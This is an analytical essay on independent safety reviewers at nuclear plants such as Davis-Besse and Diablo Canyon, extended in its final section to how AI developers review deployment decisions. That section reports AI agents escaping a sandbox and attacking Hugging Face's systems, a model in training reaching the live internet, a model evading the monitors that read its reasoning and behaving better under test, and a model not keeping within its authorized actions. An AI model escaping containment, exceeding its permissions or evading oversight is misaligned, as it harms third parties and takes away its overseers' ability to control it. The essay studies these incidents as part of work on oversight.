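In May 2002 FENOC sent the NRC its *Davis-Besse Return to Service Plan* (2002), with a draft charter for the company's restart panel attached. The draft's last page still had the heading of the offsite board's policy, so the charter seems to have been adapted from the board's rules.

The draft named the company's president as chairman and listed eight other seats. Four were for company people: the chief operating officer, the executive vice president, a new vice president of oversight and the chairman of the onsite committee. The other four were for an INPO representative, an outside consultant from the offsite board and two more consultants. A quorum was five members, including the chairman or an alternate, so the president and the other four company members could have held a valid meeting by themselves.

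The follow-up rules were better. The panel would meet at least monthly and put minority positions in its minutes. The plant had to answer each of the panel's recommendations and action items, and the panel had to approve the answer. But the panel could also make "suggestions", which needed no response, so members who wanted to avoid an argument could record a concern as a suggestion.

By August the panel looked more independent. Myers, the chief operating officer, listed its members at that month's public meeting, according to the NRC transcript. They included Buzz Cairns, who was apparently the chairman, and Chris Bakken from the D.C. Cook plant in Michigan. Another member, Lou Storz, had been at Davis-Besse in the early 1990s, so he knew the plant but was less of an outsider. The panel also had a community member, Jere Witt, the administrator of Ottawa County, where the plant is.

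Myers said the panel reported to him, the president and the executive vice president. He promised that the company would not ask to restart until its improvement programs were in place. He also said the company was looking to the panel to say that it was comfortable.

This gave the panel more influence than the draft charter did, which had not required the panel's consent to a restart. But FENOC had told the NRC that its plan contained no regulatory commitments, so the NRC probably could not have cited the company just for overruling the panel. FENOC's *Davis-Besse Return to Service Plan* (2003) gives the panel an advisory role and gives Myers final authority to restart once the NRC approves.

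Myers was also in charge of the program to improve management. Every other program in the plan had a second executive responsible for senior oversight, but the entry for his was "N/A". The panel could challenge him, though it reported partly to him.

### What the community member saw

Witt testified to a Senate subcommittee that he had attended more than sixty meetings, including the panel's monthly sessions, three full days with groups of employees and two meetings with the nuclear committee of FirstEnergy's directors. He said the company had given him free access to the plant. He also said the panel's experts had asked the toughest questions of the episode and had continually challenged one another and the staff.

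Witt wanted the panel to continue in some form, with the NRC at least observing. He thought experts reviewed a plant much better when they met as a group, and that such a group might have prevented the corrosion. But Davis-Besse already had an offsite board that met regularly, and it had not found the problem. The restart panel probably had an advantage because it met every month while the plant was shut and everyone was focused on what had gone wrong.

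It is unclear whether the panel ever rejected a plan or delayed the company's request to restart, and Witt gave no example of either. The length of the shutdown doesn't show whether it did, because the company also had to repair equipment and get the NRC's agreement to restart.

Witt had reasons to want both safety and a restart, because the county's residents lived closest to the plant and it was the county's largest employer and taxpayer. The company's president had invited him to join, so the community had not chosen its own representative, but he gave residents a way to reach the people making decisions. In a transcript published by the NRC (2002), a speaker at a November public meeting said he met regularly with Witt and heard from him about the community's concerns.

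### John B. Martin and Jack Martin

John B. Martin, a member of the offsite board, had helped assess management's decisions for the company's investigation of the corrosion. Myers's list of restart panel members included a Jack Martin, who was very probably the same person. Jack is a common nickname for John, and the draft charter reserved a seat for an outside consultant from the offsite board. Neither document confirms the match.

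If they were the same person, Martin sat on a board that missed the corrosion, then helped explain why managers had missed it, and later advised on whether the company had fixed the causes. He would have had some reason to prefer an explanation that blamed the plant's managers more than its reviewers.

Nobody questioned the overlap when Myers read out the names, and it is unclear whether anyone objected later. The draft charter barred members from reviewing activities they had been responsible for. This rule might not have excluded Martin, since a board member advises on a plant's work but is not responsible for it.

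### How the NRC tested the company's claims

The NRC's oversight panel, under Grobe, worked through a checklist of items that had to be resolved before restart. Item 4.b covered whether the company's corrections to its management and organization were working. The panel's charter also kept it in place after the restart, until it could recommend returning the plant to routine oversight.

A plant's safety culture, meaning the shared attitudes and habits that determine how much attention safety gets, was hard to inspect because the NRC had no guidelines for judging most of it. Its inspectors drew on international guidance and tested the company's own assessments instead of making a separate one.

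For one of those assessments, in February 2003, outside consultants surveyed 661 of the plant's 830 permanent staff, interviewed 88 people and observed more than 50 meetings and other activities. Performance, Safety, and Health Associates' *Safety Culture Evaluation of the Davis-Besse Nuclear Power Station* (2003) concluded that five characteristics of a good safety culture were "not yet clearly evident". For example, staff did not consistently learn from past mistakes, and some were still reluctant to take responsibility for problems. The consultants also found that many people, including top executives, confused safety culture with employees' freedom to raise concerns without fear of retaliation, which is a narrower idea because it does not cover how well the plant handles those concerns.

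The company had also developed its own method for deciding whether the organization was ready to restart. Managers representing 21 parts of the plant met for two to four days and rated many attributes of safety culture red, yellow, white or green. They then combined the ratings into overall scores.

A six-member inspection team studied this method between March and December 2003. According to the NRC (2004), when inspectors asked how managers combined the ratings, the company came up with a simple average. The inspectors warned that averaging could have led to an inappropriate recommendation to restart. With invented scores of 4 for green and 1 for red, for example, nine greens and one red would average 3.7, close to a perfect 4, even if the red concerned whether operators report mistakes. The company replaced the average with a method that relied on judgment for each rating.

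The inspectors also questioned the yellow ratings, which meant that a problem needed prompt attention but need not prevent a restart. Some of the conditions that qualified for yellow seemed too serious for that rating, and the company revised many of them.

These corrections were useful because the inspectors were reviewing the method while the company was still using and revising it, so they could fix a fault before anyone relied on the result. The company revised the method ten times during the inspection, which made it harder to compare early ratings with later ones.

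### The worse survey of November 2003

The inspection team found that the company's corrections had helped overall. The employee concerns program that replaced the ombudsman was a significant improvement, although it did not look for trends in the concerns it received. But late in the inspection, the company gave the NRC detailed results of a November 2003 survey, in which several important departments had answered some questions more negatively than in March. The NRC left item 4.b open.

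The company hired a team to find out why, and in the last week of December the team interviewed everyone available in five departments. A 12-member NRC team then spoke to six groups and to a random quarter of the staff in operations, maintenance, plant engineering and quality assurance. A decline among the plant's own auditors was especially worrying.

The NRC (2004) reported on March 31 that the two teams had reached broadly similar conclusions. Both heard about unrealistic schedules, poor communication and offensive or intimidating comments by managers. The most common complaint was the long hours, which had continued since the shutdown began. The company's team treated the complaint mainly as a matter of working time. The NRC's inspectors thought fatigue was a separate problem, because some people had found ways of coping with it that their managers didn't know about.

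The NRC's inspectors also found that managers often failed to anticipate how staff would interpret their actions, a pattern the company's team had not identified. For example, managers reorganized operating crews to improve performance, and some staff saw it as retaliation. Managers also stressed meeting a schedule that left out some of the necessary work, and staff put production ahead of quality.

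Some members of the company's team had other contracts with FENOC or Davis-Besse on the same subjects, so the inspectors did not consider the team fully independent. The inspectors saw no sign that this had affected the results, and they could say so with some confidence because they had done their own interviews. Someone who read only the company's report would have had to trust that the team was independent.

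The NRC's panel closed item 4.b. The inspectors had heard more criticism of management than in May 2003, but staff still put safety first and said they would report safety concerns. The team concluded that the corrections were effective enough to give reasonable assurance that the earlier failures would not recur. The decision was defensible, but the survey had shown that attitudes could worsen within eight months, so a plant that had to keep its improvements for years needed more than one favorable inspection.

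### Five years of outside assessments

When the NRC allowed the restart in March 2004, it also ordered the company to have outsiders assess the plant's operations, engineering, corrective action program and safety culture every year for five years. That came to four assessments a year and 20 in total.

The assessors were third-party organizations, and the NRC reviewed all 20 assessments as part of its extra inspections through 2009. It also inspected the reactor vessel and checked the results of the company's inspections from early 2005. In 2009 the NRC was satisfied that FirstEnergy had addressed the organizational problems behind the corrosion. That overall judgment is little evidence of what individual assessors found or how often they disagreed with the company.

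An undated Nuclear Engineering International report, apparently from summer 2004, described a series of small errors at the plant after the restart. A worker left a 15-centimeter hole in a floor uncovered, and another employee fell. An operator missed a check that was needed only because a repair to a broken meter was late. The NRC was trying to decide whether these were minor lapses or signs of a larger problem, and two teams of outside experts were due to examine operations and safety culture.

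The order gave the assessors a different position from that of an offsite board.

| | Offsite board | Ordered assessments at Davis-Besse |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Broad, with much left to the board's choice | The same four areas every year |
| Audience | Mainly the company's executives | The company and the NRC, as part of oversight the public could follow |
| Who had to be satisfied | The executives who received its advice | The NRC |
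| Duration | As long as the company keeps the board | Five years |

The assessments repeated the same four subjects, so readers could see whether a weakness had lasted. An offsite board, by contrast, might criticize the corrective action program one year and review training the next. But fixed subjects can also leave things out, and none of the four clearly covered what the company told its insurer about how fast the cavity had formed, which became an issue with the NRC in 2007.

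Public attention made it harder for the company to forget a bad finding. In 2003 the NRC's restart panel held regular public meetings with the company, often with a separate session for local residents the same day, according to NRC's *0350 Oversight Panel for 2003*. But attending these meetings gave people no formal power over the decision. NIRS, an anti-nuclear group, said that it and local opponents had tried to raise fire protection violations with the panel in December 2003. A licensing board refused them a hearing, and the Commission upheld the refusal in August 2004, five months after it allowed the restart.

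The need to satisfy the NRC probably mattered most. Managers at Davis-Besse had done little about warnings from quality assurance in 1999, and nobody outside the company had made them respond. Under the order, as under the ones at Millstone, they could not decide on their own that a problem was solved. This arrangement still depended on the judgment of the NRC, which had also missed the corrosion. Witt told the senators that he had seen the company's plan for changing its safety culture but no equivalent plan from the NRC.

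## Diablo Canyon and other public records of problems caught

Investigators wrote about the reviewers at Peach Bottom, Millstone, San Onofre and Davis-Besse because something had gone wrong at each plant. When an onsite committee stops a bad change, there is usually nothing to investigate. Ordinary years are better documented at Diablo Canyon in California, because a state committee has followed the plant since 1990 and publishes annual reports.

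### Why good reviews leave few traces

Suppose the superintendent in the invented valve example takes his committee's advice and sends the package back, and the engineer fits a stronger actuator. The problem the committee caught would then be recorded only in a few lines of the company's minutes. The plant would have no event to report, and the summaries that licensees send the NRC under section 50.59 cover changes they have made. The NRC would therefore read about the valve with the stronger actuator, but not the design the committee turned down.

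This makes it very hard to judge a committee from outside. Suppose engineers at one plant submit 20 faulty packages in a year and the committee catches 18, while engineers at another plant submit four and the committee catches two. The first committee catches 90 percent and the second catches half, but two faulty packages get through at each plant.

Counting rejections would not show how effective a committee is either, since 18 rejections might mean that the committee was thorough or that the engineers were careless. A committee known for hard questions might reject very little, because engineers check their work more carefully before the meeting.

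The caught problems that become public are also an unrepresentative sample. Millstone's auditors questioned the plant's battery calculations in 1994, and the finding became public because managers left it open until the NRC stepped in. If they had fixed the calculations that winter, the audit would probably never have become public. The same goes for what the offsite board at Davis-Besse noted about the air coolers in 2001.

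Managers at Millstone and Davis-Besse did neglect what their reviewers told them, but the investigators had much less reason to look for warnings that managers had heeded. Published cases therefore overrepresent ignored warnings, and they don't show that plant managers usually ignore their reviewers.

The NRC's Inspector General closely examined San Onofre's 50.59 evaluation after the plant's new steam generators failed. Dozens of other plants had replaced their generators under the same rule. Reviewers at one of them may have corrected a serious mistake before installation, but investigators have no reason to look for such a correction when the replacement works.

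### A state committee with access but no authority

Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) runs two reactors at Diablo Canyon, on the coast of San Luis Obispo County. In 1988 the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates PG&E's rates, approved a settlement of the disputes over what customers would pay for the plant. According to the CPUC's *Resolution E-5460* (2026), the same decision created the Diablo Canyon Independent Safety Committee. The committee first met in May 1990.

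This state committee is separate from PG&E's onsite committee and offsite board. The governor, the attorney general and the chair of the California Energy Commission each appoint one of its three members to staggered three-year terms.

PG&E's *Diablo Canyon Independent Safety Committee Third Restatement Charter and Compensation Letter* (2023) gives the committee broad access. The committee can ask for regular reports on automatic shutdowns, significant events, the use of safety systems and radiation exposure, and for other safety reports the plant produces. It can inspect the site and make further visits to look into a particular issue. PG&E must make sure its employees and contractors cooperate.

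The committee has no authority over plant operations or PG&E's staff. It can only make recommendations, much like PG&E's own review bodies. The NRC regulates nuclear safety, so the state could hardly have created a second regulator.

The committee sends its annual report, including its recommendations, first to PG&E, which has 45 days to reply in writing. The reply becomes part of the report, which then goes to the CPUC, the governor, the attorney general and the Energy Commission. The charter gives PG&E no right to rewrite the committee's criticism.

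If PG&E rejects a safety recommendation, any of those four can ask the NRC to start a proceeding to impose it, and PG&E can oppose the request. Anyone can file such a request, so the charter adds little legal power, though the NRC would presumably find a governor harder to ignore than a private citizen.

Since September 2022, a state law has required the committee to send its reports to the NRC and the California Legislature as well, according to the cover letter of the *Thirty-Second Annual Report on the Safety of Diablo Canyon Nuclear Power Plant* (2022). The law now also includes PG&E's duty to respond, and PG&E must send its response to the same bodies. Under this law, section 712.1 of the California Public Utilities Code, the committee stays in place until the plant has closed and all its spent fuel is in dry storage, so PG&E cannot end the reviews if it decides they are no longer useful.

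The committee must hold its meetings in public, and record and broadcast them. Some of what it reads stays private, because PG&E can mark information as confidential if disclosure might harm its business. An arbitrator settles any dispute over the label. Members must warn PG&E before they pass confidential information to the NRC or state officials, so that the company can try to prevent publication.

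### Who the reviewers are and who pays them

The conflict-of-interest rules are fairly strict about PG&E. People cannot join if they received $500 or more in income or gifts from the company in the 12 months before their first term, or if they have $2,000 or more invested in it. The charter also excludes anyone who has supported or opposed PG&E as a witness or intervenor in nuclear licensing or CPUC proceedings about the plant, which rules out some of the people who know the plant best.

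PG&E has its own offsite board, the Nuclear Safety Oversight Committee, which also uses outsiders. The charter filing describes both this board and the state committee because the CPUC requires the state committee's pay to match what PG&E pays for comparable services.

| | Outside consultants on PG&E's offsite board | State committee |
|---|---|---|
| Who they were in 2023 | Four or five people: retired nuclear executives and a retired regulator | A retired NRC administrative judge, a utility industry consultant and a professor of nuclear engineering |
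| Who chooses them | PG&E | Three state officials |
| Hourly pay | $250 to $300 | $270, plus a retainer of $10,800 a year |
| Time at the plant | At least two visits a year, typically of four days | Typically three public meetings a year, each with a plant tour, plus fact-finding visits |

PG&E's consultants and the state committee's members earn similar hourly rates and have overlapping experience. The larger difference is that PG&E picks its consultants and could presumably stop hiring them, while a committee member who annoys the company keeps the seat until the term ends. PG&E proposes the members' pay each year, but the CPUC sets it, and since 2023 the company has had to let the committee comment on its proposal first.

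The state committee's right to other safety reports seems broad enough to include the minutes of PG&E's onsite committee and offsite board. The public still might not see those minutes if PG&E marked them confidential. But the state committee's members could read them and give an opinion on the quality of the discussions, which outsiders at most plants cannot do.

A member can also serve for a long time. Per Peterson, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, joined in 2004, and his seventh term expired in June 2026. The CPUC sent the governor Peterson's name and that of Michael Quinn, a nuclear consultant who also teaches NRC inspectors. Robert Budnitz, who has served on the committee with Peterson, wrote to support him. Quinn's supporters included representatives of two citizens' groups, the Alliance for Nuclear Responsibility and San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace.

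A member who has served for 22 years can remember what PG&E said about a problem the last time it came up. This is valuable because plant managers change jobs, and a new one may offer an old explanation in good faith. But the same member may have grown used to how the plant does things.

Peterson also works part-time as chief nuclear officer of Kairos Power, which is developing a new type of reactor. The CPUC found that he had no conflict of interest because he had no income, gifts or investments from PG&E or its affiliates. This finding is little evidence of whether a member shares the assumptions of the wider industry.

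### The aging program, 1998 to 2001

One of the clearer examples of a problem the state committee caught concerns the plant's aging management program, which is supposed to control gradual wear in pipes, cables, concrete and other parts before they fail. The example appears in the *Summary of Major DCISC Review Topics*, a chapter of an annual report that seems to cover mid-2000 to mid-2001.

In 1998 PG&E moved the program from San Francisco to a group of steam generator engineers at the plant. The state committee later concluded that the program appeared to have "lost its momentum" since the move. The committee worried that the inactivity would lead to problems, and recommended that PG&E strengthen the program.

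PG&E's own quality staff also assessed the program and found that the plant was not following its procedures. The working group on aging had not been meeting. The program manager's job was supposed to be full-time but was not. Nobody had trained the engineers, mechanics and operators in aging management, and it was unclear what managers expected of the program.

In August 2000, PG&E dealt with two of the findings by revising the procedure to remove the rules that the plant had broken. It abolished the working group and replaced the full-time manager with a part-time coordinator, who could call in other people as needed. It also replaced the required annual assessment report with a "periodic" one.

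This change did not necessarily weaken the program, since a coordinator with support from management may achieve more than a working group that never meets. PG&E promised to find someone with enough time for the job. It also planned to rely more on the engineers who wrote five-year plans for each of the plant's systems, and to look for equipment the program had left out. The quality staff closed every item except a document on the program's future direction.

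The state committee accepted this as satisfactory, though it thought progress was slower than expected. That seems a little generous, because the committee had recommended strengthening the program, and the revised procedure required less staff time and less regular reporting than the old one. The committee could have asked PG&E why the lighter arrangement would work better, and what evidence would show within a year that it had. It did plan to review the missing document and keep following the program.

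The recommendation's effect is also hard to judge. In about a year, seven or eight pieces of aging equipment had failed and disrupted outages or electricity output. All were outside the main reactor systems, but some failures caused disturbances that put demands on safety systems. In late 2000 PG&E formed a 12-member team to find equipment whose failure could make the plant lose more than a full day's generation, or cut output by more than 10 percent for more than a day.

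The committee attributed the new initiatives largely to these failures. It had issued its warning before PG&E revived the program, but lost output gave managers a strong reason to act regardless of the warning. The team's first task also reflected the concern about lost output, so its search could have excluded a worn part that mattered for safety but rarely interrupted generation.

The state committee deserves credit for noticing a program's gradual decline, which is harder to spot than a broken pump because no single event marks it. The committee noticed partly because it returned to the same subject year after year. In another example of this habit from the chapter, PG&E had cut the plant's capital budget because of its debts, and the committee said it would follow up on how lower or later spending might affect safety.

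### Findings since 2022

The committee gathers much of its information on fact-finding visits. *Report on Fact-Finding Meeting with DCPP*, by Budnitz, Wardell and McWhorter, describes a three-day visit in March 2023. Budnitz was the committee member present, and the other two were consultants. They met the site vice president and the NRC's senior resident inspector, so they could compare the company's account of the plant with the regulator's. They also covered earthquake safety, a recent emergency exercise and plans for managing aging equipment if the plant ran longer than originally intended. For its June 2024 public meeting, the committee posted reports from four such visits between March and May.

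In the *Thirty-Third Annual Report on the Safety of Diablo Canyon Nuclear Power Plant* (2023), which covers July 2022 to June 2023, the committee made no recommendations. The plant may have been running well, PG&E may have dealt with problems as soon as the members raised them on a visit, or the members may have become easier to satisfy. A year without recommendations is by itself weak evidence for any of these explanations.

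The report does give readers material for checking, including the committee's conclusions and concerns, its list of open items, public comments, the full fact-finding reports, and past recommendations with PG&E's responses. A patient reader could follow one subject over several years and see whether the committee dropped it because PG&E had fixed the problem or for another reason.

Robert Rathie, the committee's lawyer, told the local public radio station KCBX (2026) that members of the public had prompted many of its investigations by coming to meetings. One subject of public interest has been embrittlement, in which radiation gradually makes a reactor vessel's steel less resistant to cracking. By July 2024 the committee had posted two reports on it by Mark Kirk, one titled "Addressing Public Concerns". It also posted two sets of corrections to the second report and Kirk's replies to a commenter.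 Outsiders would rarely learn of such corrections if a licensee's own board made them, even if it was just as careful.

Mothers for Peace, a local group that opposes the plant, drew attention to the same subject when it circulated the agenda for the committee's February 2025 meeting. PG&E was preparing to remove a capsule from the Unit 1 reactor vessel during its next refueling outage to check the state of the steel. It is unclear whether the committee's interest influenced those plans.

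The agenda also included PG&E's response to the *Thirty-Fourth Annual Report on the Safety of Diablo Canyon Nuclear Power Plant* (2025), which covers July 2023 to June 2024. If the committee had noticed a problem in the first month of that period, it would have discussed PG&E's formal response in public more than 18 months later. The annual report is far too slow to stop a mistaken change before PG&E makes it, though fact-finding reports come out sooner and managers can act after a conversation with a committee member.

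A more recent finding concerned Neutron, a search tool that uses generative AI. KCBX (2026) reported that PG&E began using it regularly at the plant in August 2025. McWhorter, one of the consultants from the 2023 visit, presented his findings at a public meeting in February 2026. He saw no significant safety concern and stressed that people still made the decisions and checked the tool's output, but he advised the committee to follow PG&E's plans for AI and review them frequently.

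The plant had been using the tool for about six months by then. The delay probably did little harm, because it is a search tool and people check its results. McWhorter's advice would help if PG&E later wanted to use AI for something more important.

### How to measure a committee's catches

Diablo Canyon's aging program and the 1999 quality findings at Davis-Besse show that reviewers can notice a serious weakness before an accident or a long shutdown. They don't show how often reviewers do this, because nobody has counted the weaknesses reviewers missed or the ones managers quietly fixed. The examples also come from a state committee and an audit department, so they are only indirect evidence about an onsite committee that meets every month to read 50.59 evaluations.

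The NRC's routine inspections would not give a reliable rate for a single plant either. Its inspectors looked at 35 items at San Onofre in 2009. If one package in 50 had a serious fault, a random sample of 35 would include none of these about half the time. Inspectors might also miss a fault in a package they examined, as the NRC's Inspector General thought they had in the San Onofre sample. And they normally see packages that have already passed the plant's own review, so their findings can't be used to count what reviewers caught.

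In a fairer test, the plant would keep each package as engineers first submitted it, along with the committee's questions and the final version. Independent engineers would then draw a random sample and look for faults in the first versions, without knowing how the changes had turned out. Comparing the faults they found with the committee's questions would give an estimate of the share the committee caught. The engineers would also miss some faults, so the estimate might be too high, but it would be much better than counting accidents.

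A plant could also test the committee directly by slipping a package with a deliberate error into a meeting. A few such packages a year would be enough. Someone would have to withdraw each one as soon as the meeting ended, in case the committee approved it and the mechanics started the work. Members might resent the trick, though control room crews already train on simulated faults.

For an offsite board, the test would need to cover several years. The company could list each finding with its date, what management did about it and whether the problem came back. The state committee at Diablo Canyon already publishes its past recommendations with PG&E's responses, so a researcher could start there. INPO is probably in the best position to compile such lists across many plants, since its evaluators already visit them all. People outside the industry could learn from the results only if INPO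 published them, at least with plant names removed.

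## How AI developers review deployment decisions in 2026

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and a few other companies train AI models that can write software, find security flaws and work for hours without supervision. In the United States, a developer doesn't need anything like a reactor's operating license to deploy such a model. The developer's own review is usually the last check before it decides whether to deploy a model to customers or to its own staff.

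The rules for reviewing deployment decisions are mostly in the developer's safety framework, a published policy that links dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One of its four headings is risk governance, which includes who makes decisions.

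### OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group

At OpenAI, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The process, as set out in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), has six steps:

1. Staff test the model and compile the results in a Capabilities Report.
2. The advisory group judges whether the model has crossed a danger threshold in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, or AI research that speeds up AI itself. It can ask for deeper tests first.
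3. If the model has crossed one, staff write a Safeguards Report. It lists the ways severe harm could happen, the protection against each, the evidence that the protection works, and the risk that remains.
4. The group recommends deployment, asks for more evidence, or finds the safeguards insufficient and proposes stronger ones or a more limited release.
5. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the decision.
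6. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

OpenAI uses two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". A High model significantly increases an existing danger, such as the risk of cyberattacks by people who already attempt them. A Critical model could create a new kind of danger. OpenAI requires safeguards before deploying a model at either level, and also during development if the model is Critical.

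The advisory group has about as much formal power as Peach Bottom's onsite committee had in 1975. The framework explicitly lets the company's leadership decide without the group's participation, so that the group cannot "filibuster". The leadership also appoints the group's members and chair for one-year terms, and the chair makes any final decisions the group needs. The group has no quorum requirement, no required mix of expertise and no seat for anyone from outside the company, though it may ask for independent expert opinions.

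OpenAI has to record the group's decision and reasoning. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and recommendations, within limits for sensitive information. That is more than most plant employees could expect to see of their committee's minutes. But no rule requires the chief executive to explain overruling the group, or the group to tell the board when that happens. The board committee can ask for reports, but it has to know when to ask.

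The group also decides doubtful cases about whether the framework covers a model. This is sensible, because the staff who want to ship an update don't get to decide whether it counts as small. But it works only if someone brings the doubtful cases to the group.

### Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The other large developers' frameworks, in the versions they published in 2025, also left the decision with executives or internal councils.

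| Developer | Who reviewed | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A "Responsible Scaling Officer", using written reports and comments from staff | The chief executive and that officer, who had to inform the board and an outside trust before deployment |
| Google DeepMind | Internal governance bodies | The same bodies, which approved the safety argument for a model that had reached a danger threshold |
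| Meta | Research and product teams, with reviewers from other fields as needed | A leadership team |
| xAI | "Risk owners" responsible for particular risks | Less clearly defined |

Anthropic has since rewritten its policy, so its current procedure may differ. The outside trust, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, can elect members of Anthropic's board, which gives it more influence than an ordinary adviser. However, its only part in any one release was to receive the decision and the papers behind it.

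Frontier AI safety policies often describe oversight in general terms. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists accountability as a common element but describes it as developers' "intentions" to set up internal and external oversight. A developer can sincerely intend to do this without having settled who has the final say the night before a launch.

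### The Hugging Face incident and reviews that come too late

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves with software tools) could exploit security flaws. The agents escaped from their sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain them, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. METR reported in August that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had taken part in the attack.

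The agents were working on a test, not for customers, so a review of a public release would not have covered what they were doing. OpenAI later concluded from retrospective tests that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the incident. If so, OpenAI protected Hugging Face from its experiments less well than it protected the public from its released models.

Another weakness of reviewing a model before release is that the testing has already happened. The advisory group needs test results to judge a model, and staff can only get those results by running it. If the model is strong enough, the test itself is dangerous. A reactor's onsite committee reviews unusual tests before the plant carries them out, and tests of such a model need the same kind of review.

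OpenAI's framework covered significant agents that only staff would use, if they were a substantial advance in capability. It also required protection against misbehaving models before large-scale internal deployment at the High level in cybersecurity. But the company had focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, mainly internal deployments and the largest training runs. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that it had not monitored every run in which a model used tools. As at San Onofre and Davis-Besse, the scrutiny that work received depended a good deal on how people had classified it beforehand.

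By August 18 OpenAI had changed several of its rules:

- Code written by a model has to run in a stronger sandbox, and the company is building its controls so that one compromised system does not by itself open a path to the internet.
- Automated monitors must watch all tool-using tests and all tool-using reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, then its leading released model.
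- If the monitors report a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the staff on call have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the work.

The last rule is the best of the three. At Davis-Besse, staff treated a problem as minor until someone proved it was serious. OpenAI's rule reverses that burden of proof, at least for the most serious alerts. It also lets people on call stop work, a power the advisory group does not have over a release. OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of running the models it covers.

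OpenAI then replayed the records of the July incident through the new system. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that, in the replay, the monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This result is encouraging, but the people who built the system already knew what to look for.

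On September 20, an OpenAI model in training used a configuration error in the network's address system to reach the live internet, from which it was supposed to be isolated. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began looking at the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. It has also built a "Control Room" that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of a stop order.

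### The release of GPT-6 Astra

The review of Astra, OpenAI's next major model, took place during these changes.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did or announced |
|---|---|
| August 7 | Could not rule out that Astra was at the Critical level in cybersecurity |
| August 18 | Had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release; its largest planned run stayed on hold |
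| August 28 | Restarted a large training run under new safety and security requirements |
| September 1 | Declared Astra Critical and its safeguards sufficient for release |
| September 3 | Released Astra to a limited set of organizations, with wider access to follow within days |
| September 9 | Added explanations to its safety report about the limits of its tests |

The first entry comes from OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI published it the day after reaching the conclusion reported there, and deserves credit for telling the public so quickly when it had no finished safeguards to announce.

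*Path to Astra* (2026) presents OpenAI's evidence for the September 1 decision. One reason for the Critical designation was that experts had watched Astra find unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combine them into a working attack. OpenAI based its case for release on tests of two kinds of protection. The first was protection against people trying to misuse the model. Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in a set designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other safeguards were in place in case Astra did not refuse. The second was protection against misbehavior by the model itself. OpenAI built a test modeled on the Hugging Face incident, with hard tasks and a tempting way to cheat by attacking nearby systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat this way in 56 percent of runs and Astra in none.

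OpenAI also restricted what most users could do with Astra. At first, only a small group of testers would have access to it for advanced cybersecurity work, and a program for defenders would follow. OpenAI warned users that the public version would refuse or interrupt some legitimate work. A limited release like this is one of the options the advisory group can recommend, and it was a reasonable compromise for a model that could help both attackers and defenders.

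The evidence on monitoring makes the decision look weaker. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of the release, reports that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to reveal incriminating information there. When testers told it to evade the company's monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI was relying on monitors that read this reasoning to provide a second layer of defense. It noted that the findings came mostly from tests in which it had instructed the model to evade the monitors, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often overall.

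Six days later, OpenAI revised its detailed safety report, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), to stress that a lack of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings. A model may also behave better when it recognizes a test. Astra made no attempts to cheat in the cheating test, which was encouraging but weaker evidence of how it would behave when used in a company. A skeptical reviewer would have wanted this explanation in writing before the deployment decision. The advisory group may well have had it, but the public received the fuller explanation after the release had begun.

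The rules were also a problem. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI had to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards, and it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. On August 18 it announced that it would revise the framework. Two weeks later, still using the old thresholds, it announced both that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were sufficient. The company described what the safeguards had to prevent but did not say how effective they had to be.

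In practice, OpenAI had held back much of the work for weeks and had strengthened its controls as soon as it suspected the model might be Critical, so the halt rule may have had its intended effect. Outsiders can't confirm this, because OpenAI decided when the rule began to apply, what would satisfy it, and whether Astra had satisfied it.

### Who decided

In *Path to Astra* and the release-day overview, OpenAI writes that "we" reached these conclusions, without naming a person or body. Under the framework, the advisory group would have reviewed the capability and safeguards reports, and chief executive Sam Altman or someone he designated would have decided. Neither document reports what the group recommended, whether any member disagreed, whether the restrictions on cyber features came from the group, or whether the board's committee examined the decision before September 3.

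The decision-makers had a commercial interest in the outcome. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI regarded sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue and a main priority for its new chief revenue officer. This doesn't show that money influenced the decision, and the company limited access to the features it hoped to sell. But the leadership that wanted those sales also appointed the advisory group and could overrule it.

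It is also unclear how much staff support the group had that summer. The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, the month before. OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). This matters because an advisory group of busy leaders depends on others to run the tests and write the reports.

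### GPT-6.1 Astra and the rules since September

Late in September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorized to do. OpenAI confirmed in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on November 18, that it had held the model back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

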